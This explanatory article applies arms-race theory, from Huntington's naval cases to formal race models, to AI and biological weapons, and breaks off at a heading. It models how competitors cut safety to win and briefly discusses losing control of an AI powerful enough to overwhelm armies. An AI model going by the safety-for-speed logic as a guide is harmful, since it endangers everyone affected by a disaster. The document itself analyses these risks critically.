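# Qualitative arms races in AI and biological weapons: racing for a new and dangerous technology

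## Arms races in numbers and arms races in invention

An arms race is a peacetime contest in which two states or alliances build up their weapons in response to each other. Political scientists distinguish two kinds. In a quantitative arms race, the rivals mostly build more of the weapons they already have. In a qualitative arms race, they try to replace those weapons with new, more effective ones. The best-known arms races involved armies, battleships and nuclear missiles. Artificial intelligence (AI) and biological weapons have revived interest in qualitative races, because developing either could cause a disaster that reaches well beyond the competing states. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) treats competition to develop either technology as a qualitative arms race, and points out that a competitor can go faster by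 spending less on safety.

The metaphor of military competition as a race dates from the Victorian era. Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson (2016), in *Arms Races in International Politics*, date its first use in the House of Commons to March 1894, when the Radical MP William Randal Cremer attacked a "mad race of naval expenditures". They also warn that the metaphor can mislead. Arms races have no start or finish line, unlike athletic races, so scholars have trouble saying when routine modernisation becomes a race.

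The distinction between the two kinds comes mostly from the American political scientist Samuel Huntington. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defined an arms race as a progressive and competitive increase in armaments, in peacetime, by two states or coalitions with "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". Because the increase must be competitive, he did not count the expansion of the United States navy in the 1880s and 1890s, which was carried out with little regard to any other fleet. In an arms race, each side sets its own arms by looking at the other's, which, he noted, requires some knowledge of what the other has. Each side usually aims for a particular ratio of arms, with a weaker state seeking parity or an equal one seeking superiority.

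Neither kind of arms race was common before the nineteenth century. A sailing warship of 1850 differed little from one of 1650, and a ship that took a few months to build could serve for most of a century, so a navy gained little by inventing. Armies could not grow much either, because only a small class took part in war. Industry and conscription removed both limits. Most races since then have mixed expansion with innovation, so the two kinds are best understood as tendencies.

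### Soldiers, steamships and ironclads

Huntington's main example of a quantitative race is the rivalry between the French and German armies from 1871 to 1914. The two states competed over how many men they kept under arms in peacetime and how many reserves they could call up. A German army bill of 1880 added 25,000 men, and its preamble cited far-reaching military reforms abroad. In 1887 the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, used a French general's agitation for a bigger army to push through another expansion. France reorganised its army in 1889 and greatly widened the duty to serve. Germany added 20,000 men in 1890 and a larger number in 1893.

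Countries did not respond to each other as automatically as this list suggests. After 1893 Germany's rulers believed that no other power could surpass their army, and they turned to building a navy until 1911, when French and Russian strength alarmed them. The pause also had a domestic cause. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Strength of the German Army (1890–1914)*, the army's size held steady as a share of the population, partly because conservatives feared that rapid growth would bring in socialist workers and dilute the aristocratic officer corps. A race in soldiers draws on the whole of society, so domestic opposition can slow it.

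Britain and France also competed first in numbers. For nearly a century the French navy had kept about two-thirds as many seamen as the British. In 1841, as relations soured over Syria, Tahiti and Spain, France raised its number almost to the British level. But Britain had the stronger industry and could win a race in numbers, so the future Napoleon III pushed for steam. In 1850 France launched the *Napoléon*, a 92-gun ship with a screw propeller, and Britain had nothing to match it until the *Agamemnon* two years later. The ironclad, a warship with iron armour, came next. Huntington's figures show how the lead moved from one class of ship to the next.

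| Date | Class of ship | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Sailing ships of the line | 73 | 45 |
| 1858 | Sailing ships of the line | 35 | 10 |
| 1858 | Steam ships of the line | 29 | 29 |
| 1861 | Screw battleships afloat | 53 | 35 |
| May 1861 | Ironclads, finished or under construction | 7 | 15 |
| February 1863 | Ironclads ready for action | 4 (116 guns) | 4 (146 guns) |
| 1866 | Ironclads | 19 | 13 |

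By 1858 Britain led France only in ships that were losing their value. It built more steamships than France over the next three years, but France had moved on to armour. French yards stopped laying down wooden ships of the line in 1856, then laid down four ironclads in 1858 and two more in 1859. The British Admiralty kept building in wood through 1860, and in 1861 it requested the largest timber purchase in its history. From 1860 to 1865 France equalled or led Britain in ironclads. A British military historian quoted by Huntington wrote that "supremacy at sea passed from Britain to France". By 1866 Britain had more ironclads, with heavier guns, and the two navies had returned to roughly their original ratio of three to two.

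Huntington concluded that invention favours the weaker side for a while, but that the long-run result depends on other things, chiefly resources and will. The case supports both conclusions, though luck also played a part. France held its lead for about five years, and the same historian thought it might have changed history if the two countries had gone to war in that time. They stayed at peace for reasons unrelated to iron plate.

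### When the stronger side invents first

A navy that leads in the old weapon has good reason not to introduce a new one. For most of the nineteenth century, Britain's rule was never to introduce anything that made existing ships obsolete, and to outbuild any rival who did. In 1904 Sir John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, proposed to break the rule with an "all big gun" battleship, the Dreadnought. Many in Britain thought this would make their own fleet obsolete. One naval expert later calculated that Britain had to write off 75 warships and Germany only 28. In 1908 Britain had 63 of the older battleships to Germany's 26, but had authorised only twelve Dreadnoughts to Germany's nine. Germany could now hope for parity, which had been unattainable in the older class.

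Fisher went ahead because he thought others would build the ship anyway. The United States authorised two similar vessels in March 1905, and Germany was moving toward building them too. His reasoning fits a game-theoretic model, which describes mathematically how each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Germany, far behind in old battleships, gained from building the new type whatever Britain did. Britain would have preferred that nobody build it, but if Germany was going to, Britain did better to build first. Both therefore build, and this is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its own choice alone. Britain could still regret the result, because its lead, though it survived (the German Dreadnought fleet peaked in 1911 at 64 percent of the British one), was smaller than if both had abstained.

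Huntington saw the same structure in the American debate of 1949–50 over the hydrogen bomb, which uses nuclear fusion and is far more powerful than the atomic bombs of 1945. Again, the state that led in the existing weapon had to decide whether to make it obsolete. In both debates a small group of enthusiasts insisted that the weapon was inevitable, humanitarian statesmen and conservative experts wanted to go slow, and the government went ahead. "In an arms race," Huntington wrote, "what is technically possible tends to become politically necessary." He thought the rival's later conduct proved both decisions right. The Soviet Union exploded its own hydrogen weapon only ten months after the American one.

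That proof is weaker than it looks. A rival that soon follows may have been going to build the weapon anyway, or the leader's decision may have sped it up. Ten months is too short for a programme that began in response to the American test, but the gap doesn't show how much the earlier American decision spurred Soviet work. The evidence is better for the Dreadnought, because other navies had plans for such a ship from 1903.

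### Why Huntington thought invention was safer

Huntington ended his essay by suggesting that a qualitative race "may well be a most desirable form of competition" between the United States and the Soviet Union. He preferred treaties that limit numbers to treaties that limit inventions, because he thought limiting numbers would steer rivals into the less dangerous contest.

Huntington's argument begins with the balance of power. In a race of numbers, the state with more resources and determination pulls ahead and, once well ahead, stays there. Huntington compared this to a marathon of unknown length, in which a runner about to fall behind may pull out a gun. A race of inventions is more like a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a new starting line. Every new weapon cancels part of the old lead, so rivals stay closer when inventions come faster. If Germany had introduced a super-Dreadnought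 in 1909, Britain would have had to start again and could never have built up its clear margin of 1912. Huntington believed that war is less likely between equals, so he concluded that this tendency towards parity favoured peace.

Huntington argued that one side was unlikely to make a breakthrough and keep it to itself, because rivals nearly always invent at about the same time. Before the First World War, private firms developed most weapons and sold them to any government that wanted them. Later, governments took over the research and kept it secret, but separate teams working on the same problem still tended to reach the same answer at about the same time. The slower side could also catch up during production, because a new weapon took several years to go from design to quantity output. News of it leaked in the meantime, and the rival could start its own programme before the inventor had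 enough of the weapon to matter. In 1957 the two superpowers were nearly level on long-range missiles. Huntington treated the American monopoly of the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 as an exception, because the United States had developed the bomb for a different war against a different enemy.

The two kinds of race also place different burdens on the public. A race of numbers takes an ever larger share of money and men from civilian life, and a government that wants its people to bear this must stir up hostility to the enemy. In time the public may come to prefer war to a continued arms race. A race of inventions mostly moves money from old weapons to new ones. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships. It also fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, when Britain was introducing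 the Dreadnought. Scientists and small specialist firms do much of the work, and most people need not take part. Costs rise steeply only if a state keeps its old forces alongside the new ones.

Some of these figures support Huntington's argument less than he wanted. The Dreadnought comparison starts in 1903–04, before Fisher made his proposal, so the new ship cannot explain the whole fall. Huntington also pointed to American budgets between 1953 and 1956, when the armed forces were adopting nuclear weapons, but the Korean War ended in 1953, so spending would have dropped anyway.

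For Huntington, the main question in a quantitative race is "How much?", meaning how much a country will take from civilian uses and give to the military. In a qualitative race it is "How soon?", meaning how quickly the new weapon should replace the old. The drawback he saw in moving soon was that useful ships or aircraft lost their value early. He did not explore a further drawback, which is that a state afraid of being late will also try to save time on testing and precautions.

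Huntington's argument also contains a tension. He held that war is most likely in the opening phase of a race, when the challenged state must decide how to respond and neither side knows where the balance will settle. But he also wrote that with rapid innovation "arms races are always beginning, never ending". Together, these claims seem to imply that a qualitative race keeps returning to its most dangerous phase. He could reply that the political quarrel begins only once, since both sides keep the same ratio goals whatever the weapon. This partly resolves the tension, but each new weapon still creates uncertainty about strength.

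### Counting the outcomes

Huntington listed thirteen arms races between 1840 and his own day but did not label each one by kind. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editor added labels and outcomes, drawing on the judgment of Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University and others. The results below count the Anglo-French naval race as mixed, as Huntington's own account suggests.

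| Kind of race | Ended in war | Ended in arms control | Petered out | Still open in 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely quantitative | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Mainly qualitative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The evidence is thin, even though four of the six finished quantitative races ended in war and only one of the other six did. If the kind of race made no difference, the quantitative group would still include at least four of the five races that ended in war about one time in eight by chance. Those five races also ended in only two wars, one in the First World War and four in the Second. The list contains no finished race that was mainly qualitative. The only candidate, the Soviet-American race, was still running in 1987 and later ended without a war between the superpowers.

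The outcomes of these races correlate more strongly with length than with kind (numbers or invention). Of the six races that lasted seven years or less, five ended in war, and none of the longer ones did. Huntington also predicted this, but the pattern calls for caution because a war cuts short the race that precedes it.

The dates are open to dispute. Gray (1974), in *The Urge to Compete*, doubted that listing races by outcome had taught anyone much, and reported the political scientist John Mueller's objection that Huntington recorded a peaceful outcome for the Anglo-German naval race because he ended it in 1912. If the race is extended to 1914, it ends in war, as do two of the six mixed races in total. There is some support for the later date. 1914-1918-Online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* (2014) lists British fear of the German naval build-up among the factors that contributed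 heavily to the outbreak and spread of the war.

An approaching war may also be the cause of an arms race in numbers rather than its result. A note in the 1987 reprint suggests that a state that expects to fight soon will buy large numbers of whatever weapons exist, while a state that expects years of peace has time for long research. If so, a government could not make itself safer by shifting money from buying weapons to research.

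### What the statistics measure

Later researchers replaced the short list with larger sets of cases. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined which serious disputes between major powers turned into all-out war. Wallace estimated how fast each side's arms spending was growing before the dispute and multiplied the two rates to get an index that was high only when both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed such a race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the 71 others.

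Such a large gap drew criticism of both the index and the choice of disputes. Horn (1987), as summarised by Emery-Xu and colleagues, found that brief bursts of rapid arming did not raise the risk of war. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) reran the test with the measures proposed by Horn and another critic, Paul Diehl. The link between arming and war held whichever measure or set of disputes she used, and dropping the most contested pairs of states from the two world wars changed little. She also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had scored as peaceful were between countries that were at war with each other within five years.

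In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) argued that researchers still had to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. The link would be spurious if, for example, a territorial dispute led two states both to arm and to fight. In *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik*, Sample (1998) still found a strong link after accounting for the issue at stake, the history of disputes, the balance of power and the burden of defence spending. Even a real link would not necessarily mean that arming was a mistake. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser distinguishes races that endanger a state from build-ups that its situation requires. A state in real danger may be right to arm and still end up at war.

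The statistics make a fair case that mutual build-ups are dangerous, or at least a warning sign, but they do not test Huntington's thesis that qualitative races are safer. The studies compare states that were arming with states that were not, rather than races in numbers with races in invention. Wallace's index rises with spending, so if Huntington was right that a race in invention leaves budgets flat, the index would barely register one. Some of the 71 disputes that Wallace counted as having no arms race may then have taken place during a race in invention.

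Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, extended the analysis to minor states. Mutual build-ups raised the chance of war in disputes between two major states and between two minor ones, but not when a major state faced a minor one. After the Second World War, they no longer raised the chance of war between major states. Huntington would have expected this if the superpowers had switched to racing in quality, but nuclear weapons could explain it equally well, by making war between them too frightening.

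### The Soviet-American race

In *The US/Soviet Arms Competition* (1974), Colonel Richard Jennings of the US National War College tried to test Huntington's argument on the US-Soviet case. He began with working definitions, which most earlier writers had avoided. In a quantitative race, one side's arms grew by an average of at least 5 percent a year for three years or more, and the other side made a matching increase within a year plus the time needed to field the weapon. In a qualitative race, new kinds of weapon made the old ones obsolete about every five years.

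By these standards the superpowers ran a quantitative race from 1949 to 1953 and possibly another from 1961 to 1968. After that the race was mainly qualitative, at least on the American side. Jennings counted six revolutionary changes in long-range nuclear forces in 28 years. Apart from the extra costs of Korea and Vietnam, American defence spending stayed roughly level after 1953, as Huntington would have predicted, but Soviet spending kept climbing. American opinion also calmed down, with the share of Americans who viewed the Soviet Union favourably rising from 5 percent in 1954 to 34 percent in 1973. Jennings had no comparable polls for the Soviet public.

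He also found the two kinds of arms race hard to separate. Each revolutionary weapon set off a new contest to build more of it. In the late 1960s the United States stopped adding missiles and began fitting them with several warheads that could each strike a separate target. This change could count either as an invention, because it made single-warhead missiles obsolescent, or as an increase in numbers, because the number of deliverable warheads rose sharply.

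Jennings gave Huntington qualified support, noting that tension had eased as the race became more technical and the two sides drew level. But he named other possible causes, including the Soviet Union's need for troops on its Chinese border and both countries' vulnerability to nuclear destruction. With only one case, nobody can separate the effect of invention from the effect of fear. Jennings also wrote that a qualitative race would be easier on the nerves of the population, but not necessarily on those of the elite, who had to worry constantly that more accurate warheads might destroy their missiles on the ground.

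That worry is the core of the opposing case. In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, Intriligator and Brito (1984) built a mathematical model of a missile war between two nuclear states and showed that piling up weapons could lead to war or to peace, depending on what each side had at the start and at the end. When they applied the model to a qualitative race, they found that it could promote crisis instability, in which each side is tempted to strike first because it may lose its weapons by waiting. Having equal numbers of missiles does little to remove that temptation if either side could destroy most of the other's in a surprise attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the effect marginal, and Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, showed that similar models give very different results when their assumptions change. The model therefore doesn't refute Huntington, but it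 does establish that an invention can make war more likely while the two sides remain equal, a possibility that his argument from parity leaves out.

### What a dangerous technology changes

The evidence mildly supports Huntington's view for the weapons he had in mind. Whether his reassurance also applies to biological weapons or advanced AI depends on three assumptions that he had little reason to question.

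He assumed that each invention is modest. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that he concentrated on relatively small innovations, for which the main drawback of moving ahead was that existing weapons lost their value sooner. In February 1863 France had about a quarter more guns on its ironclads than Britain. That edge might have won a battle, but it did not let France dictate terms. If a technology brought a sudden and very large gain in power, winning the race for it would be worth as much as winning the whole series of races.

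Huntington also assumed that the side in second place can catch up. This depends on a weapon taking years to go from design to useful quantity, and on the leading side not acting in the meantime. If a state could use a new technology almost at once, most of that time would disappear. Leaders also do not always favour waiting. Huntington recorded that after 1945 a small but articulate group of Americans urged preventive action before the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb. Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, wrote in his commentary on the reprint that if Soviet leaders ever got ahead, they might risk using their advantage before the West could catch up.

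Finally, he assumed that development itself harms nobody. A badly designed ironclad mainly endangered its own crew, but a pathogen that escapes from a weapons laboratory can infect the neighbours, the rival state and countries that never joined the race. Economists call this an externality, a harm to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A government that weighs only its own losses will take more of this risk than the world as a whole would accept. Parity does not protect against such an accident, and two evenly matched rivals may each feel they have no time to be careful.

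## What the winner takes

France's lead in ironclads was modest and short-lived. Many people who write about AI instead expect a winner-take-all race, in which the first to succeed gets nearly the whole prize. The term combines two claims, that coming second is very bad and that a small lead is enough to come first. Either can be true without the other. A week's lead might decide which of two allied laboratories makes a discovery, even though both countries would benefit equally from it. Two hostile states might both dread losing a race for a weapon, but if nobody yet knows how to build it, the result would depend largely on luck rather than on a small lead.

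### The cost of coming second

Formal models of technology races use a number called enmity to measure how much a team minds losing to a rival. The term comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI works safely, 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival wins safely. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The model excludes enmity above 1, which would mean that a team preferred a disaster to a rival's safe success.

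Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same scale for states, write enmity as η, and give two reasons why it might be high. One is hostility. The United States presumably took greater risks to build an atomic bomb before Germany than it would have taken to build one before Britain. The other is a technology that shifts power so sharply that the loser is no longer secure. By contrast, states developing a new fighter jet are unlikely to cut many corners on safety, even against a bitter rival, because coming second would do them little harm. The name "enmity" is therefore slightly misleading, since two states on decent terms could have high enmity in this sense if the loser would be at the winner's mercy.

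*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every field, or to pause. Its "winner's advantage", a number from 0 to 1, combines hostility, the speed at which winning turns into military strength, and benefits that spread to the loser, such as new medicines, which lower the number. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less harmful a loss of control has to be for a mutual pause to be stable. The size of the prize therefore matters for policy, and assuming a huge one settles much of the question in advance.

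### How far a small lead goes

Decisiveness, written m, is the strength with which a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Research is seldom that orderly, since a weaker team may hit on the right idea first. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck with a formula that economists call a logistic contest success function. Each competitor has a performance k, which is its capability minus its safety level, and competitor i beats competitor j with probability

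e^(m kᵢ) / (e^(m kᵢ) + e^(m kⱼ))

For a given m, competitor i's chance of winning depends only on its lead, kᵢ minus kⱼ. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by e^(m kᵢ) gives 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)). If m is 0, each competitor has an even chance of winning, whatever the lead. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 1, which is the limiting case Armstrong and colleagues studied.

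| Lead in performance | Chance of winning at m = 5 | At m = 10 | At m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 52% | 55% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 73% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 99% | Almost 100% |

The safety level is the chance that deployment goes well, so a competitor can gain 0.1 in performance by accepting ten more percentage points of disaster risk. Near parity, each percentage point of safety a competitor gives up raises its chance of winning by about m/4 percentage points, which is 1.25 points at m = 5 and 12.5 points at m = 50.

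Decisiveness tends to be low when the science is new and nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the technology improves on an existing one. Nobody has a good way to measure it. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how confident scientists and officials sound about the work ahead, which is a rough guide at best.

Enmity (η) and decisiveness (m) amplify each other's effect on the value of a lead. If the winner is sure to deploy safely, a lead of 0.1 raises a competitor's expected score, compared with being level, by η times the increase in its chance of winning. With enmity at 0.9 and m at 50, the lead is worth 0.44, nearly half the value of a safe win. If enmity falls to 0.1, the lead is worth only 0.05, although the leader still wins 99 percent of the time. If enmity stays at 0.9 but m falls to 5, the lead is worth 0.11. Competitors have strong reason to cut corners only when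 both enmity and decisiveness are high.

### The case for a decisive advantage from AI

People who urge the United States to race usually expect AI to bring what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning before disputing it. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. AGI could do most or all labour, and many such systems working together could speed up science and economic growth. A state that got far enough ahead in both would also gain a military lead. If the systems also did AI research, each generation would help build the next one faster, and this "intelligence explosion" could turn a small lead into a huge one.

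Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the boldest version of the argument in 2024. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that a lead of "mere months could be decisive", because months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. He expected the military advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents. Others add that the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely. Some formal models assume a decisive advantage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, sets the second mover's payoff at about zero, which amounts to an enmity of 1.

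The length of a lead doesn't determine whether it is decisive, though. A few months could be enough if the leader immediately used the lead to disarm everyone else. But if a rival could still destroy the leader's cities, even a ten-year lead might never be decisive.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, identify two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The new AI must increase military capability suddenly or very rapidly, because during a gradual rise other states would keep up or interfere. It must also undermine nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not at anyone's mercy. Both conditions are hard to meet, and most of the dispute is about whether AI could meet them.

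### Would the prize be there?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that one level of AI may dominate another only when the gap between them is wide, which they illustrate as level 30 against level 15, whereas proponents of racing seem to imagine a level that dominates even the one just below it. They also cite earlier work on general-purpose technologies, which suggests that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Robotics has progressed more slowly than software, so a state with very advanced AI might still have to wait for its factories to produce those weapons.

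A large lead is also hard to gain. More computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make catching up easier than pulling ahead. A laggard can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation, or steal the better model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where level five can withstand the best-resourced states. A desperate laggard could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

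The obvious reply is that an intelligence explosion could open a wide gap before anyone caught up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a decisive advantage requires someone to control the AI, and that very fast development makes losing control more likely. Katzke and Futerman go further by assuming, for the sake of argument, that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If AI could overwhelm every army on Earth, they argue, losing control of it would be as dangerous as losing the race. If it could do so suddenly, its makers would have very little time to develop new methods of control. The few people who commanded it would also hold a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which weakens the case for racing to protect democracy.

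Rivals would also react. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma over secrecy: if spies can copy the leader's work, the lead disappears, but if they can't, a nuclear-armed rival that sees its deterrent about to fail has a reason to attack first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly objects that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable harm.

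The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could end nuclear deterrence. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that AGI would provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect missile defence. Nobody can rehearse such an operation under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Reliability matters because an attacker that destroyed all but a few warheads could still lose several cities.

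These objections weaken the case for racing but do not defeat it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call none of their points conclusive. In their summary, they first give a state 4 points for racing alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the rival does. They then lower the 2 to 1 for the dangers of racing and the 4 to 3 for doubts about the prize, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Yet with these figures a state that races never does worse than one that holds back. It scores the same 3 if the rival abstains, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore rests on their further claim that a state can influence whether its rival races. Katzke and Futerman make the same point with an example. If a state sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own AI, and a 20 percent chance that its rival will build one if the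 state holds back, it will go ahead unless an agreement can lower the 20 percent.

### How long leads in AI last

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of AI capability has come from the United States, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The order among American laboratories has changed over time, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind each slightly ahead of the frontier's trend on the index at some times and about six or seven months behind it at others.

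Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also close. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. *The ATOM Report* (2026) shows that the leading Chinese open models overtook the leading American ones in late 2024 and have stayed ahead since. These findings suggest that the Chinese lag in early 2026 was near the short end of its range. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, citing Stanford University's AI Index. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives the gap as 9.3 percent in January 2024 and 1.7 percent in February 2025. If the measures are comparable, most of the narrowing came in 2024.

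No company has turned a lead in capability into control of the market. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains, reports that the largest supplier has 19 percent of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. It describes model-making as contested between two states but competitive among firms.

A lead in computing power looks harder to close. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and does not expect it to reach 141,000 until early 2028. Huawei is also far behind Nvidia, its American rival, in making chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. It expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to rise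 from nearly three times to nine over the same period. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total output of computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. These figures compare two companies rather than two countries, but a gap that size will not close in a few months.

So far, leads in models have lasted months, while leads in computing power have lasted years. The short leads in models are strong evidence against the idea that today's leader will stay ahead. They are weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner's argument, which requires only a lead of a few months at the right moment. If automated research made AI advance four times as fast, a developer seven months behind would be missing as much progress as one 28 months behind is now. Computing power would then matter more, because a laggard that stole a model would still lack the machines to run as many copies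 of it as the leader. The evidence is therefore consistent with a modest prize for the winner today, but a much larger one remains possible if AI takes over most AI research.

### What a biological weapon would win

Biological weapons have a longer record than AI, and it suggests that the winner of a race gains little. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since the start of the twentieth century, and never more than ten at once. Most programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. Only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have developed the means to spread biological agents on a large scale. Japan made the only large-scale use of biological weapons, against China during the Second World War.

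One problem is blowback, or harm to the side that uses the weapon. A contagious disease may spread back to the attacker's own soldiers and cities. A state could choose an agent that does not pass between people, such as anthrax, but it would then give up the spread that makes a pathogen so destructive. Cross and Carus think that COVID-19 has made a deliberate release even less attractive to governments by showing how unpredictable a pandemic is.

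Biological weapons also make a poor deterrent. A state has to reveal a weapon to deter others with it, but nearly every country has joined the treaty that bans biological weapons, so the programmes are secret. A state with nuclear weapons gains little from adding a second and less predictable threat. France, Britain and the United States all gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones. It is also unclear what winning would mean. Large programmes tend to rely on factories that can start production when needed rather than on stockpiles, and there is no accepted way to tell who is ahead. The remaining uses are mostly covert, such as assassinations, sabotage and attacks on crops or livestock, where the attacker can deny responsibility.

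Cross and Carus conclude that a biological arms race is highly unlikely. They infer that biological weapons have little value because they have rarely been used. This inference is not conclusive, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and few people think nuclear weapons useless. The Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades, is a large exception whose motives need separate treatment. But the other evidence supports their conclusion, especially the decision of three nuclear powers to give up biological weapons.

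Biological weapons are still dangerous to develop, because a pathogen can escape from a laboratory before anyone has won the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite genetic evidence that the influenza epidemic of 1977–78 probably began with a virus from a research laboratory. They also cite a study that found about one accidental infection for every 100 years of full-time work in high-security American laboratories. A government can lower these risks by working more slowly and carefully, which is the choice the models describe. The models' account of disaster therefore fits biological weapons well, although their account of the prize does not. If governments judged the prize correctly, the weapon itself would create little enmity, and they would have little reason to hurry.

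### Racing for a prize that may not exist

Governments act on the prize they expect, because nobody can know the real one until somebody has won. Suppose the true enmity in a race is 0.2 but both sides believe it is 0.9. At m = 10, a lead of 0.1 is really worth about 0.05, but each side will value it at 0.21 and give up safety accordingly. The resulting risk of disaster is as high as if the enmity really were 0.9.

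Karl Mueller argues similarly about war in another chapter of the collection edited for RAND and Perry World House. Even if a disarming strike with AI is not technically feasible, a state that fears its rival is close to being able to launch one may attack to prevent it. Fearon could be right about nuclear deterrence and still not reassure the people who command the missiles. Leaders' statements can increase these fears. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", and a foreign government cannot safely dismiss that as rhetoric.

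Racing can also spread the belief. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the United States and China were not yet racing to AGI, citing modest government spending, the movement of researchers between countries and the release of open-weight models. They warned that if one state started to race, the other might be persuaded that the prize was real and that restraint was hopeless. The second state's response would then seem to confirm the first state's fears.

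A mistaken belief about decisiveness can do similar damage. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid, certain progress could lead states to take needless risks. Their example was excitement about language models, when the experts they cited saw a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at all jobs by 2060. AI has since advanced so quickly that the example looks poorly chosen, but the warning still applies to any technology whose promoters exaggerate how close success is.

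The Allies organised their biological weapons programmes in the Second World War to be able to retaliate against German biological attacks, and overestimated how advanced Germany was. In the American case, though, Cross and Carus think poorly sourced intelligence served to justify a programme that influential scientists already wanted. They also point out that Russia has spent a decade accusing the United States and others of developing biological weapons, but that there is no sign any country has started a programme in response. An accusation seems to start a race only if a government believes it or has other reasons to act as if it does.

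## How competitors trade safety for speed

A competitor that believes, rightly or wrongly, that there is a prize to win has to decide how much danger to accept for a better chance of winning it. Shipbuilders in the ironclad race rarely faced that choice, but it is central to a race for a pathogen or a powerful AI. Armstrong and colleagues modelled the choice in a 2013 report, which a journal published in 2016. Emery-Xu and colleagues later extended the model to races in which luck matters.

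### The basic model

Two competitors each start with a capability, x, which they cannot change during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that such races are usually too short for a state to enlarge its budget much. Each competitor then chooses its safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its performance is x minus s, so each unit of safety lowers performance by one unit. Only the winner deploys the technology, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

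With the scores given earlier (1 for a safe win, 1 − η for a rival's safe win and 0 for a disaster), a competitor i that wins with probability P has an expected score of

P × sᵢ + (1 − P) × (1 − η) × sⱼ

Extra safety makes a win worth more but also less likely. Each side chooses the safety level that best balances these effects given the other's choice, and the race settles at a Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues imagine the teams getting there in small steps, with one cutting its safety a little and the other responding by cutting a little more. The examples below assume that each side knows the other's capability, and secrecy changes the results.

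### When the better performer always wins

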